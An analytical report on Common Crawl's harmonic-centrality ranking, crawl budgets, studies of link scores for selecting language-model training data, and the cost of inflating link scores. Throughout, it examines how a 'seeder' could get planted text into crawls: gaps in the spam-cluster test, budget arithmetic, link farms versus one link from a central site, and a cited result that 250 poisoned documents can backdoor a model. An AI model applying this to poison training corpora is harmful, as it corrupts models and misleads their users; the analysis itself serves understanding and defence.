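Nagel's talk lists 26 .edu domains with their ranks among all domains. Stanford was 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank, and Harvard was 98th and 295th. Brigham Young University ranked above Carnegie Mellon by harmonic centrality (394th and 438th) but far below it by PageRank (2,736th and 593rd). A developer who gave extra weight to the top 500 domains would favor all 26 if they used harmonic centrality, but only Harvard, MIT and Stanford if they used PageRank.

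In the largest disagreement that Meusel and colleagues report, miibeian.gov.cn ranked 13th by PageRank on the domain graph but 3,243rd by harmonic centrality. Every Chinese website must link to this government site. Most of its links probably came from one part of the web, which left it several steps away from everything else.

Harmonic ranks can also change abruptly. *CC rank checker* shows that helpscout.com rose from 88,190th in September 2026 to 2,239th in October, while peaceplea.org fell from 1,889th to 99,245th. The site attributes such moves to changes in both the links and the pages crawled. The moves may be so large because harmonic scores bunch together. Gong, McCarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Harmony in the Australian Domain Space*, found that the scores of Australian domains formed several separate peaks, with a similar pattern each year from 2018 to 2023. Distances are whole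 numbers, so domains the same number of steps from the web's best-connected sites probably have similar scores. Gaining or losing one important link could then move a domain from one peak to the next, past tens of thousands of others. A developer who gave extra weight to the top 10,000 domains would have given it to peaceplea.org in September but not in October.

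## How Common Crawl uses link scores to divide its crawl

Common Crawl uses a link score, harmonic centrality, to decide how many pages to fetch from each domain, before developers apply any blocklist or content filter. Link scores therefore affect the training data of developers who use Common Crawl, even if they never look at the scores. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) that no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

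The crawler has to leave most pages out. According to Nagel, a monthly crawl of about 3 billion pages contains links to more than 25 billion different addresses.

### From PageRank to harmonic centrality

From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl ran a crawler it had designed and calculated PageRank in-house. It then relied on blekko, a search engine company that donated its rankings and metadata for 140 million sites and 22 billion pages. Common Crawl hoped this data would help it avoid spam, pornography and heavily optimised sites, and it no longer had to discover pages itself. But IBM bought blekko in 2015, and the occasional donations that followed, of up to 400 million addresses, did not give the crawler enough to fetch.

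Baack reports that the main task of the engineer who joined in 2016 was to end this dependence. Simply following links tends to bring in spam, so he ranked sites by harmonic centrality, which he considered better at avoiding spam than other link scores. Common Crawl made its first web graph in 2017, partly to get a ranked list of hosts for expanding the crawl. The July 2017 crawl, which Sebastian (2017) announced on the organisation's mailing list, started from the top 50 million hosts in that graph. It added 300 million new addresses found within four links of those hosts' home pages and another 250 million from their site maps.

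A corpus that goes back to 2013 therefore contains some pages selected using a search company's rankings and others selected using Common Crawl's own.

### One turn of the loop

Since 2017 each crawl has helped to determine the next:

1. Common Crawl extracts the links from three monthly crawls, builds a domain graph and ranks the domains by harmonic centrality.
2. Each domain's rank sets a limit on how many of its pages the crawler may fetch.
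3. The crawler gathers candidate addresses. In the setup that Nagel described in 2023, about 4 billion came from links in the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from 20 million site maps. A quick one-day crawl from 40 million home pages supplied 1.5 billion more.
4. Within each domain, the crawler prefers pages with high scores. It derives these from the domain's score and the links between pages, then adds points for pages it has never fetched or hasn't fetched for some time. Common Crawl adjusts the minimum score until the list reaches the planned length.
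5. The crawler works through the list. About 4 billion addresses on 45 million domains yield 3 billion pages on 35 million domains, and the links on those pages go into the next graph.

In *URL seeds?*, a thread started by Allison (2024), Nagel described the crawl as a stratified sample in which each domain is a stratum and its rank determines its sample size.

Link scores now feed back into the crawl faster. One graph used to guide three crawls, but in late 2023 Common Crawl began to build overlapping graphs. Lindahl (2023) explained in *Web graph for May-Oct-Nov-2023 released* that this would let rankings update more rapidly. Common Crawl now builds a graph after every crawl. The graph for May to July 2026 came out on 28 July, and the next crawl began on 7 August. A link that the crawler first finds in September counts in that month's graph and the next two, then drops out unless the crawler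 finds it again. A seeder who pays for links now waits about one month before those links can affect the crawl, down from as much as three.

The loop also favours sites that already rank highly. The crawler fetches more pages from highly ranked sites, so it finds more of their outgoing links, and the sites they link to move up in the next ranking. Paris and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the domains available to the crawler form a persistent core, while the rest come and go. Their model simplifies by assuming that core domains never disappear and that every crawl includes them. The estimate also can't separate the effect of the loop from the tendency of popular sites to stay popular.

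Nobody has shown that the ranking picks the right sites. In a thread started by Behrendt (2022), *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Greg Lindahl, who is now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wished for an independent measure of whether the ranking works. Nagel had compared it with other public site rankings but felt unable to say which was better. The public versions of the others list only the top million sites, which is too few to guide a crawl.

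### What a better rank buys

According to Nagel, a top domain in 2022 could have up to 35 million addresses in a crawl, spread over up to 500,000 subdomains, with at most 150,000 addresses on any one host. A domain below rank 64 million, or one new to the crawler, could have up to 1,000 addresses and six subdomains, with at most 800 addresses per host. For domains in between, he specified a "log distribution" but gave no formula.

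One way to fill the gap is to draw a straight line from rank 1 to rank 64 million on a chart where both axes are logarithmic. The limit for a domain is then:

35,000,000 × rank^(−0.582)

The table illustrates this curve with sample points, and its limits on hosts are calculated in the same way. Only the first and last rows are Nagel's figures.

| Rank | Addresses per domain | Addresses per host | Subdomains |
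|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 630,000 | 20,000 | 6,400 |
| 1 million | 11,300 | 2,700 | 83 |
| 50 million | 1,150 | 860 | 7 |
| 64 million | 1,000 | 800 | 6 |

On this curve, a domain that rises from rank 50 million to rank 1 million gains about 10,000 addresses per crawl, nearly a tenfold increase. If all its pages are on one host, its limit rises only about threefold, from 860 to 2,700. It must spread its pages over at least five hosts to use the full allowance, but extra hosts cost almost nothing.

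The result depends heavily on how many domains share the top limit. If the first 1,000 domains all had the limit of 35 million, a domain at rank 1 million would get about 51,000 addresses, and the same rise would bring a fortyfold increase.

Common Crawl seems not to have published newer limits. In October 2024 Nagel wrote in Allison's thread that the approach was the same apart from "minor changes in weight factors and thresholds", and Paris and colleagues still list host budgets and centrality thresholds among the crawler's settings. *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) presents a Common Crawl dataset with one row for every host in every crawl. Outsiders could try to estimate the current limits from it by looking for where page counts level off among hosts of similar rank.

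If the cutoff is still at rank 64 million, a domain can cross it when the graph changes size, even if the domain's own links stay the same. According to Common Crawl, the domain graph had 207.6 million domains in the June to August 2025 edition and 97.7 million in the edition two months later. With the same cutoff in both editions, the share of domains below it would have fallen from 69% to 34%.

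A seeder can also get a larger crawl budget by registering more domains. The 10,000 addresses gained in the illustration equal the combined limits of ten new domains, which would cost $100 at the hypothetical price of $10 each. For a seeder who wants only a larger crawl budget, faking a rise to rank 1 million would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $100.

This comparison assumes that the crawler reaches each new domain's limit, which it usually doesn't. The August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million domains, with an average of 65 pages each, while the graph built from that crawl and the previous two contained 119.7 million domains. A higher rank may therefore help a site more by getting the crawler to visit at all than by raising its limit.

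The Pravda network's English-language site has probably risen well above the bottom of the domain ranking. DFRLab found that it grew to about 40,000 pages within a year, or more than 3,000 new pages per monthly crawl. That is about four times what Nagel's limits allowed for a host on a bottom-ranked domain. Links to the site from outside the network may partly explain this.

### The spam cluster of October 2017

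In October 2017 the crawler ran into a large cluster of linked spam sites. By Nagel's account, the crawler fetched 56 million pages, or 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 domains in the cluster. Links had revealed many more sites in the cluster, with 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains. For every subdomain, the crawler has to look up a network address and download robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch.

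Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains per domain and trying to detect and block the worst clusters. The subdomain limit protects the crawler's time more than the data. Under the 2022 limits, 70,000 unknown domains could still supply 70 million pages in total, more than the cluster did in 2017, though from at most 420,000 subdomains.

Nagel needed a yes-or-no rule for detecting spam clusters that worked with almost no labelled examples, because the clusters change quickly. He looked for domains with a poor rank but an unusually large number of subdomains or outgoing links. In an example from a 2021 graph, he multiplied each domain's harmonic rank by its number of known subdomains and sorted the results. The top domain ranked about 34 millionth and had 993,576 subdomains, for a product of 34 trillion. Blogspot.com had five times as many subdomains but ranked 24th, so its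 product was only 124 million and it came about 2.4 millionth in the list. Once the rule has identified a few spam domains, Common Crawl can find others by looking for a group of sites that can all reach one another by following links.

The subdomain test misses manufactured sites that use a single host. For such a site the product equals its rank, so even the last domain in a graph of 118 million would score lower than Blogspot, and any cutoff that caught it would also catch Blogspot. The test on outgoing links can find a badly ranked link farm, but not a site that carries planted text and links to very little. If a seeder's sites don't link to each other, the search for connected groups won't find them either.

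A network on one domain can also pass if it has acquired real inbound links. If it had 100 subdomains and a rank of 1 million, the product of the two would be 100 million, again below Blogspot's.

These gaps partly reflect the rule's purpose. Nagel considers some spam in the data acceptable, since spam is part of the web. Baack reports that staff monitor the crawl and intervene by hand only for spam, to keep the crawler from getting trapped. A propaganda site that is easy to crawl does not trap the crawler.

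### Why a larger budget may not produce more training text

A crawl budget is a maximum, and even the largest sites rarely come close to it. The crawler obeys sites' restrictions and waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so it can make at most about 242,000 requests to one host during a 14-day crawl. In Common Crawl's figures for December 2025, Blogspot supplied 19.4 million pages, Wikipedia 4.3 million, and YouTube 274,000.

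The crawler also uses much of its capacity to refetch pages. Only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl had addresses that were new to Common Crawl. A developer who merges many archives and removes duplicates, as the Olmo team did, gains little from the refetched pages unless their text has changed.

For a developer who merges archives, a small budget mainly causes delay. Suppose a site has 10,000 unchanging pages and the crawler always picks ones it hasn't fetched yet. On the illustrative curve, collecting them all would take nine monthly crawls at rank 50 million and one at rank 1 million. After nine months, the merged archives would contain the same pages either way. The real crawler comes fairly close to this, because it gives extra points to unfetched pages and, as Common Crawl (2026) explains, returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A high rank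 matters most for sites that publish faster than the crawler collects, and for text that appears shortly before a developer's cutoff date.

The extra pages may also be worse. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in "more junk". The same probably happens within a site, since the crawler takes the best-scoring pages first. The remaining pages may be mostly lists of links and near-copies of other pages, which text-filtering rules and deduplication tend to remove. If 10% of a site's first 1,000 pages survive filtering but only 2% of the next 9,000 do, fetching ten times as many pages raises the number that survive only from 100 to 280.

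Neither Nagel nor Paris and colleagues followed pages from the crawl to a finished corpus, so the real survival rates are unknown. They may well be higher for some seeders than for honest sites. A seeder who uses a language model to write every page as a separate article could keep the survival rate nearly constant as the budget grows, whereas an ordinary site eventually runs out of articles.

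## Whether link scores improve training data

Common Crawl uses a link score to decide what to fetch, and a developer could use one again to decide what to keep. Researchers have tested link scores in both roles by training small models on text selected in different ways. Choosing the best-linked pages or sites never clearly improved the models and mostly made them slightly worse. The one reported gain came from mixing the best-linked sites with the worst-linked ones, and it is small enough that chance could explain it.

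### How the experiments compare training sets

The experiments all use a method from DataComp-LM, a public test bed released in 2024. A researcher builds a training set, trains a model on it with a fixed recipe, and tests the model on a fixed set of tasks. Only the data changes, so a difference in scores should reflect the data. The main measure is the CORE score, an average over 22 or 23 tasks, including school science questions, quiz questions, sentence completion and closing brackets in the right order.

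DataComp-LM subtracts what a model would get by guessing before it averages the task scores, so 25% on a four-choice test counts as zero. The 2026 experiment described below averages the raw percentages, which makes its scores look much higher. A 39.8 there is no better than a 27.5 in DataComp-LM, and scores can be compared only within one experiment.

### Keeping only the best-linked sites

The DataComp-LM team started with Common Crawl text that had passed RefinedWeb-style rules. A model trained on this text had a CORE score of 27.5. Keeping only the top 20% by PageRank lowered the score to 26.1. Keeping the pages that a small text classifier rated highest raised it to 30.2. The classifier was trained to distinguish a set of good examples, mostly written by GPT-4, from ordinary web text.

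*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that the DataComp-LM team tried several PageRank cutoffs and that none beat random selection. Badoni, Chen and Wang tested other link scores with a method they call WebGraphMix. They used a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of about 200 billion tokens and a graph of 13.9 million hosts joined by 439.6 million links. They gave each page its host's score and discarded the 5% of pages whose host was missing from the graph. They then selected 28 billion tokens by score and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on them.

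A model trained on randomly selected pages averaged 39.8. Models trained on pages from the most central hosts averaged 39.4 with betweenness centrality, 39.2 with Katz centrality and 39.6 with eigenvector centrality, which the team used as a substitute for PageRank. In eigenvector centrality, a host's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of the hosts that link to it. Unlike PageRank, it doesn't divide a host's score among its links, so it only loosely approximates PageRank, but the result is in the same direction as DataComp-LM's.

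One likely reason is that people link to popular sites for things other than their text. The samples that Badoni and colleagues print from the most central hosts include a stock listing from Google and a notice from YouTube that a transcript could not be loaded. Such pages are useful to visitors, but a model learns little from their text.

Before the tests began, Common Crawl had already used harmonic centrality to decide how many pages to fetch from each domain, so poorly linked sites were underrepresented in both pools. The results therefore show what a second round of link-based selection adds, but provide little evidence about the effect of the first. None of the tests used harmonic centrality itself.

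### Letting links steer the crawl

Studying how a crawler's choice of pages affects training data requires varying the crawl. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) did this in *CRAW4LLM* by simulating crawls within a set of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each simulated crawler started from the same 10,000 random pages. In every round, it collected the 10,000 pages it ranked highest in its queue and added their links to the queue, until it had 20 million pages.

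The crawlers differed only in how they ordered the queue. One ranked pages by in-degree, the number of pages that link to them, which the team found closely tracks PageRank. Another used random scores, and the third, CRAW4LLM, used scores from the DataComp-LM text classifier. The team trained a model with 411 million parameters on each crawler's collection and scored it on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 1 means every answer is right.

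| Crawl order | Crawl 20 million pages, keep all | Crawl 40 million, keep the best half by text |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 0.156 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.175 | 0.196 |
| Text classifier | 0.213 | not tested |

A model trained on pages crawled by in-degree (the number of inbound links) did worse than one trained on pages crawled at random, even though the simulation favoured in-degree. It counted each page's inbound links across the whole graph, while a real crawler can count only the links it has found so far.

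The disadvantage shrinks when a text filter follows the crawl. It falls from 0.019 to 0.010 when the crawlers collect twice as many pages as they need. When they collect four times as many, the individual task scores average about 0.195 for in-degree and 0.198 for random order, but each model had only one training run, so a gap that small is not meaningful. Real pipelines discard over 90% of what they crawl, more than any of these runs did. A link-based crawl may therefore do little harm to the finished corpus if the crawl is large and the text filter is good.

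This experiment also used the in-degree of single pages, while Common Crawl scores whole domains. The pages with the most inbound links are often home pages, contact pages and terms of use, which have little worth reading. A domain with many inbound links can still contain many good articles, so the result is weak evidence about domain scores.

Ordering the queue by text was far more efficient than ordering it by in-degree. CRAW4LLM collected 20 million pages, or 2.2% of the graph, and these gave 95% of the score that the team got by choosing from the best tenth of all 900 million. The team extrapolated that a crawler guided by in-degree would need to collect 96 million pages to match this, so CRAW4LLM needed 21% as many. However, a crawler has to download a page before it can score the text, and when every page visited is counted, CRAW4LLM needed 48% as many downloads as the in-degree crawler.

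The method works because pages that score well tend to link to other pages that score well. Links therefore carry information about quality, but it depends on which page they come from, and a plain count of inbound links ignores that. A crawler guided by text would help seeders, because if the classifier gives a planted page a high score, the crawler fetches it sooner and then follows its links to other planted pages.

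### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

The positive result for link scores comes from using both ends of the ranking. When Badoni and colleagues took half of the tokens from the hosts with the highest betweenness and half from those with the lowest, the average rose from 39.8 to 41.4. Taking a quarter of the tokens from the highest-betweenness hosts gave 40.5, and taking three quarters gave 41.0.

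They explain this by saying that a model learns different things from the two kinds of host. Central hosts connect distant parts of the web and should expose a model to patterns it can reuse across subjects. Peripheral hosts hold specialised text that appears nowhere else. The ten hosts with the lowest betweenness include a performing arts producer in Stockholm, a site with the rules of a charity raffle, and a page of job advertisements.

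To test this idea, the team sorted the 23 tasks into five groups and compared models trained on only one kind of host:

| Hosts selected | Common sense | Comprehension | Knowledge | Reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Central (betweenness) | 56.7 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Peripheral (betweenness) | 57.4 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 39.5 |
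| Central (Katz) | 56.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 39.1 |
| Peripheral (Katz) | 57.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 20.2 | 40.2 |

One of the paper's main claims is that central hosts improve reasoning by 1.4 points over random selection, but the corrected gain is 0.8. The paper gives 19.0 as the reasoning score for random selection, while its table gives 19.6, which is the average of its scores for the four tasks (15.8, 42.3, 17.1 and 3.1). Peripheral hosts chosen by the same Katz score improve reasoning by 0.6 points, so the two kinds of host differ little on these tasks.

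The evidence that peripheral hosts help with knowledge is somewhat better. The gain is a little over one point for both betweenness and Katz scores. However, the benchmark classifies a set of law school logic puzzles as knowledge. Without them, the gain for betweenness falls to 0.8 points, while the gain for Katz rises to 1.4.

The clearest difference is on *Jeopardy!* quiz questions, which a model must answer in its own words and can't easily guess. The model trained on random pages got 15.3% right. Models trained on pages from central hosts got 10.1% when centrality was measured by betweenness and 12.0% when it was measured by Katz, while those trained on peripheral hosts got 14.5% and 16.5%. Central hosts seem to be a poor source of the facts that quizzes ask about. The winning half-and-half mix also did worse than random selection here, with 13.0%, while the text classifier reached 26.8%.

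### How much of the gain could be chance

Badoni and colleagues trained each configuration once and calculated no error bars, according to the checklist attached to an earlier version of their paper. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds would get different scores, and nobody has measured how large the difference would be in this setting. But several clues in the paper suggest that 1.6 points is not a large gap.

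The best mix differed between model sizes. The team repeated the experiment with smaller models, which had 412 million parameters and were trained on 8.2 billion tokens. Random selection averaged 32.5 at this size. The half-and-half betweenness mix, which had won at the larger size, averaged 31.5, one point worse than random. The best of the six mixes drew a quarter of its tokens from hosts with high Katz centrality and averaged 32.6. At the larger size, the same mix was 0.3 points worse than random.

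The paper describes the gain as growing from 0.1 to 1.6 points as models get bigger, but the two numbers come from different recipes, each the best of several tried at that size. Even if no recipe made any difference, the best of several would usually beat a single run on randomly selected data. A real effect that appears only in larger models would also fit these numbers, and repeated runs would be needed to tell the two explanations apart. At the larger size, five of the six mixes beat random selection, which is some evidence of a real effect. However, all six comparisons use the same random-selection run, so an unlucky result in that run would make every mix look good.

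Another clue is that a few erratic tasks supply most of the gain. Three of the 23 tasks account for 57% of it:

- On CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test, the score rose from 24.1% to 31.8%. One of the smaller models got 36.7% on the same test, so it doesn't seem to measure ability reliably at this size.
- On the bracket-closing task, the score rose from 15.8% to 23.1%.
- On the logic puzzles, it rose from 21.3% to 27.0%. The scores fit a test of 230 questions, so the mix answered 13 more correctly. Guessing gets 20%.

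A rough correction is to drop every task on which the random-selection model scored less than five points above guessing. That removes seven tasks. One of them is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which a model that always answers yes gets about 62%, more than most of these models managed. The averages change as follows:

| Selection | All 23 tasks | 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8 | 43.9 |
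| PageRank substitute | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| Text classifier | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Text classifier and betweenness mix | 43.8 | 48.1 |

On the 16 tasks, the link-based mix gains 1.0 points over random selection, nearly half of it from a task on closing brackets, while the text classifier gains 3.7. The mix scores closer to the classifier across all 23 tasks, mostly because of tests on which the models were close to guessing. The PageRank substitute loses a full point on the 16 tasks, in line with the loss in DataComp-LM. These figures are only a rough guide because the five-point cutoff is arbitrary and the remaining tasks are also noisy.

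Calculating the link scores takes little compute compared with training a model. Katz centrality took under three hours on one graphics processor, and betweenness took under six hours on four. Together that is at most 27 processor-hours, although the paper gives the total as fewer than nine. Training one of the larger models took about 360 processor-hours. PrincetonPLI's *cc-centrality-scores* now offers precomputed scores for Common Crawl's host graph, so a developer doesn't have to calculate them, and a seeder can look up how a site ranks.

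### Adding a link score to a text classifier

The paper's best result, 43.8, came from combining betweenness with the text classifier, which averaged 42.3 on its own. Badoni and colleagues also varied the link score, the formula and the share of central hosts. Every combination beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They conclude that links carry information that the text does not.

The printed formula makes this hard to believe. Before combining the scores, the team converts each one to a number between 0 and 1:

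normalised score = exp(score − highest score)

To choose central pages, it multiplies the normalised betweenness of a page's host by the normalised quality of the page and keeps the pages with the highest product. The normalised scores are exponentials of the original betweenness b and quality q, so this is the same as ranking pages by b + q. Betweenness therefore works as a bonus added to the quality score.

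| Host | Bonus added to quality score |
|---|---|
| facebook.com | 0.198 |
| google.com | 0.118 |
| youtube.com | 0.107 |
| en.wikipedia.org | 0.025 |
| Most hosts | 0.00001 or less |

The quality score is a probability between 0 and 1. A Facebook page with a quality score of 0.30 would rank equally with an ordinary page at 0.498. But for nearly all of the 13.9 million hosts, the bonus is far too small to change the order of two pages unless their quality scores were almost equal. The normalised factor is 1 for Facebook and about 0.82 for most hosts, with almost no variation among them.

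For the peripheral half, the team divides betweenness by quality and keeps the pages with the lowest results, which is the same as ranking by q − b. Betweenness now lowers a page's rank instead of raising it, but again it affects only a few giant platforms. So if the team used the formula as printed, both halves of the combined mix consist mainly of pages that the classifier scores highly, often the same pages, and the "central" and "peripheral" labels mean very little.

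The effect of the few giant platforms depends on the spread of the quality scores. If most pages score close to zero, even Wikipedia's 0.025 could lift many of its pages over the cutoff. The combined training set could then differ noticeably from one selected by the classifier alone, but only in how much text comes from perhaps a few dozen famous hosts.

Katz centrality provides a better test because its scores vary even less. Slides from a talk by Badoni and colleagues show most hosts scoring between 0.000275 and 0.0004, so the combined ranking for either half should be almost identical to the classifier's. Yet all ten combinations with Katz centrality averaged between 43.0 and 43.2, about 0.8 points above the classifier alone. Since these models should have been trained on nearly the same data as the classifier's model, the most likely explanation is that the classifier's single run scored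 unusually low. On BoolQ, that run got only 50.8%, while eleven of the eighteen combined models with published task scores got over 60%.

The final gain of 1.5 points has the same weakness. BoolQ and CommonsenseQA account for 63% of it, and the combined model's 62.4% on BoolQ is about what it would get by always answering yes. On the 16 tasks where scores are well above guessing, adding betweenness to the classifier raises the score by only about half a point.

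The smaller models' results give another reason to doubt the formula. The combinations labelled peripheral averaged 30.0 to 30.5, well below the 32.5 for random selection. On easy science questions they got about 39%, compared with 45% for random selection and 56% for the classifier. A rule that favoured high-quality peripheral pages should not produce such a poor model. These results look more like the effect of keeping the pages with the lowest combined scores, which would mostly be the worst text. At the larger size, combinations with the same label did well, so the team may have changed the rule between the two sets of runs.

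This experiment probably gave link scores very little influence, so it does not rule out that they could add something to a text classifier. A fairer test would replace each host's raw score with its rank among all hosts, since an ordinary host would then differ clearly from an obscure one.

### Showing the model the site's name

A developer can also use a page's origin without weighting by it. Gao and colleagues put the host name in front of each document, and their model needed a third fewer tokens to reach the same score. That gain is more convincing than any a link score has produced, and the method discards no text.

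Random strings worked as well as real names in that experiment, because the benefit came from knowing which pages belong together. WebGraphMix discards that information, which may be why link scores help so little. It reduces each host to a single number, so a children's science museum and a payday lender can have the same score. Badoni and colleagues suggest combining their scores with a system that sorts pages by topic and format. On its own, such a system averaged 42.1 in their tests, 0.7 more than the link-based mix, but setting its weights required training 512 small trial models.

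### Accuracy and planted text

All of these experiments measure general ability. None of the 23 tasks covers a disputed election or a current war, and none tests whether a model repeats false claims from its training data. The broadest test of knowledge among them, MMLU, has four-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. All the larger models in the WebGraphMix experiments scored between 23% and 27% on it, about what guessing would give. Models this weak can't be used to determine whether one training set is more truthful than another.

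None of the teams added planted text to its pool either, and the CORE score would be unlikely to detect it. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to backdoor a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up 0.0015% of a 28-billion-token training set. A link score could exclude all or none of them without changing the CORE average by a tenth of a point.

A developer worried about seeders might accept a small loss of general ability if a link score really kept planted text out. In these experiments, selecting only central hosts lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points on all 23 tasks and by 0.6 to 1.0 on the 16 more reliable ones, while the text classifier raised them by several times as much. Using both might therefore still give much better results than random selection.

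A strict cutoff would probably have a greater downside for a large model. The WebGraphMix runs needed only about 14% of the available tokens, so the central hosts had more than enough text. A developer who needs most of the pool would have to repeat the central hosts' pages many times or use a looser cutoff. The half-and-half mix avoids this problem, but it reserves half of the training set for obscure hosts of the kind a seeder can set up in an afternoon.

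Central hosts are not necessarily trustworthy. The ten hosts with the highest betweenness in the WebGraphMix graph include Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. Three little-known sites, which publish articles on subjects such as business marketing and a shuttle service from Denver to Vail, are also in the top ten and rank above the English Wikipedia.

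## What it costs to raise a site's link score

A seeder can raise a site's link score by building a link farm, a group of sites set up to link to it, or by getting a link from a well-connected site that already exists. Which works better depends on the score. PageRank rises in proportion to the size of the farm. A farm barely raises harmonic centrality, but a single link from a well-connected site can raise it greatly.

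### PageRank and link farms

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out which link farm structure gives the target site the highest PageRank. In that structure, every farm site links only to the target, the target links only to farm sites, and any links from outside go to the target. Their proof concerns pages, but the same algebra applies to a graph of domains.

Let T be the target's score, F the score of each farm site, k the number of farm sites and N the number of sites in the whole graph. E is the score that reaches the target through links from outside. Each farm site gets its share of random jumps plus an equal part of what the target passes on, and the target collects from all of them:

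F = 0.15/N + 0.85 × T/k

T = 0.15/N + E + 0.85 × k × F

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

T = 3.6E + 0.46k/N + 0.54/N

The factor of 3.6 comes from the loop between the target and the farm. About 72% of the target's score (0.85²) returns to it, then 72% of that, and so on, for a total of 3.6 times the original amount. One farm site is enough for this. In *Manipulation of PageRank and Collective Hidden Markov Models*, Sheldon (2010) explains the gain by following a random surfer. In a two-site loop, a surfer who leaves the target returns in two steps unless a random jump comes first. He puts the usual gain at a factor of three to four.

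The second term grows with the farm, because random jumps land surfers on farm sites, which send them to the target. In a graph of 100 million domains, a farm of 100,000 adds 0.046% of all PageRank to the target's score, or about 46,000 times the average domain's score. Scores sum to at most 1, so no more than about 2,200 domains can score that high, and the target must be one of them whatever the rest of the web looks like.

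The multiplier can easily shrink, because any link from the target to a domain outside the farm reduces it. Common Crawl's graphs count links that load fonts and scripts, so an ordinary site links to many outside domains without its owner thinking about it. If the target links to one farm site and ten outside domains, the multiplier drops from 3.6 to 1.07. If it links to 100 farm sites and the same ten outside domains, the multiplier is 2.9.

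Seeders with several sites to promote can raise their scores further by joining their farms. In an ordinary farm, the target gets 46% of the farm's total score, and the rest stays on sites that nobody needs to promote. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that if two targets link to each other instead of back to their farms, together they get 85% of the two farms' combined score.

Sheldon proposes a score based on hitting time, which removes the multiplier. The score measures how soon a surfer reaches a site after a random jump, so the site's own outgoing links can't affect it. A link farm still helps, because some of the jumps land on the farm.

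### What happens when fake sites are free

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied the same weakness in terms of sybils, which are fake identities under one person's control. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) draws on their work and that of Bianchini and colleagues to describe the best attack on PageRank. The attacker removes all links to other people's sites and creates as many fake sites as possible, each of which exchanges links with the target. Each additional fake site helps. Cheng and Friedman also proved, in Liu and colleagues' summary, that any non-trivial score that is the same for every observer is open to manipulation by sybils.

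Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, give a short proof that also applies to harmonic centrality. Suppose a spammer copies every site and link on the web. Links alone don't show which copy is the original, so if a score is calculated only from links, one copy must get at least half of the total, and it could be the spammer's. Only a score that starts from some sites known to be honest can avoid this. They also cite HITS, a link score from 1999 that was reportedly unusable by 2007 because spammers could manufacture high scores at no cost.

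The proof assumes new sites are free. But if the graph's nodes are registered domains, copying 100 million of them at a hypothetical $10 each would cost $1 billion. The proof rules out a perfect link score of this kind, but it doesn't show that every such score is cheap to fake.

### The same farm under harmonic centrality

Each farm site that links to the target adds 1 to the target's score, so a farm of k sites adds k. No other arrangement adds more, and links from the target back to the farm don't raise the target's score.

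Whether that is a lot depends on other sites' scores. Suppose all 100 million domains can reach a hub, most of them in three steps. The hub's score is then about 100 million × ⅓, or 33 million. A farm of 100,000 domains costs $1 million to register and adds 100,000 points, which is 0.3% of the hub's score.

A target with no links except those from its farm would score very low. A small blog with one link from an ordinary site that scores 10 million scores at least 5 million, fifty times as much as the farm's target. Under PageRank, however, the same farm puts its target in the top 2,200.

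### One link from a central site

Suppose the hub links to the target. Every site that can reach the hub in three steps can then reach the target in four, so each adds ¼ point to the target's score, compared with the ⅓ point it adds to the hub's. The target gets about 25 million points, three quarters of the hub's score. To gain as much from a farm, the seeder would have to register 25 million domains, which would cost $250 million.

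The fraction doesn't depend much on the exact distances. If 10% of sites are two steps from the hub, 60% are three and 30% are four, the target still gets 75% of the hub's score. The assumption that every domain can reach the hub is less realistic, because Common Crawl has no record of outgoing links from domains it hasn't visited. If only 40 million domains can reach the hub, the hub scores 13 million and the target 10 million, which is still a hundred times what the farm of 100,000 adds.

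PageRank treats the same link very differently because it divides the hub's score among all the domains the hub links to. The table shows how many farm domains would raise the target's score as much as one link from the hub, if the hub holds 0.1% of all PageRank:

| Domains the hub links to | Farm domains needed, PageRank | Farm domains needed, harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,700 | 25 million |
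| 1 million | fewer than 1 | 25 million |

A link from a large directory raises a site's PageRank less than a single $10 link-farm domain does, but raises its harmonic centrality more than any link farm ever built.

However, crawl budgets depend on ranks rather than scores, so linking to many domains still partly dilutes a hub's links. Suppose the link from the hub is the target's only inbound link. Every other domain the hub links to is also within one step of the hub, so it scores at least as high, give or take a point. If the hub links to 5 million domains, the target ranks about 5 millionth at best. On the illustrative curve for crawl budgets, that rank allows about 4,400 addresses per crawl, compared with 1,150 at rank 50 million and 11,300 at rank 1 million. To reach the top million with a single link, a seeder needs one from a central site that links to fewer than a million domains.

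Counting links by domain matters most for blogging platforms. In the domain graph, a link from any blog on wordpress.com counts as a link from the whole platform, and a blog there can be free. But the platform also links to many other domains, so such a link probably lifts a site out of the bottom of the ranking without bringing it near the top.

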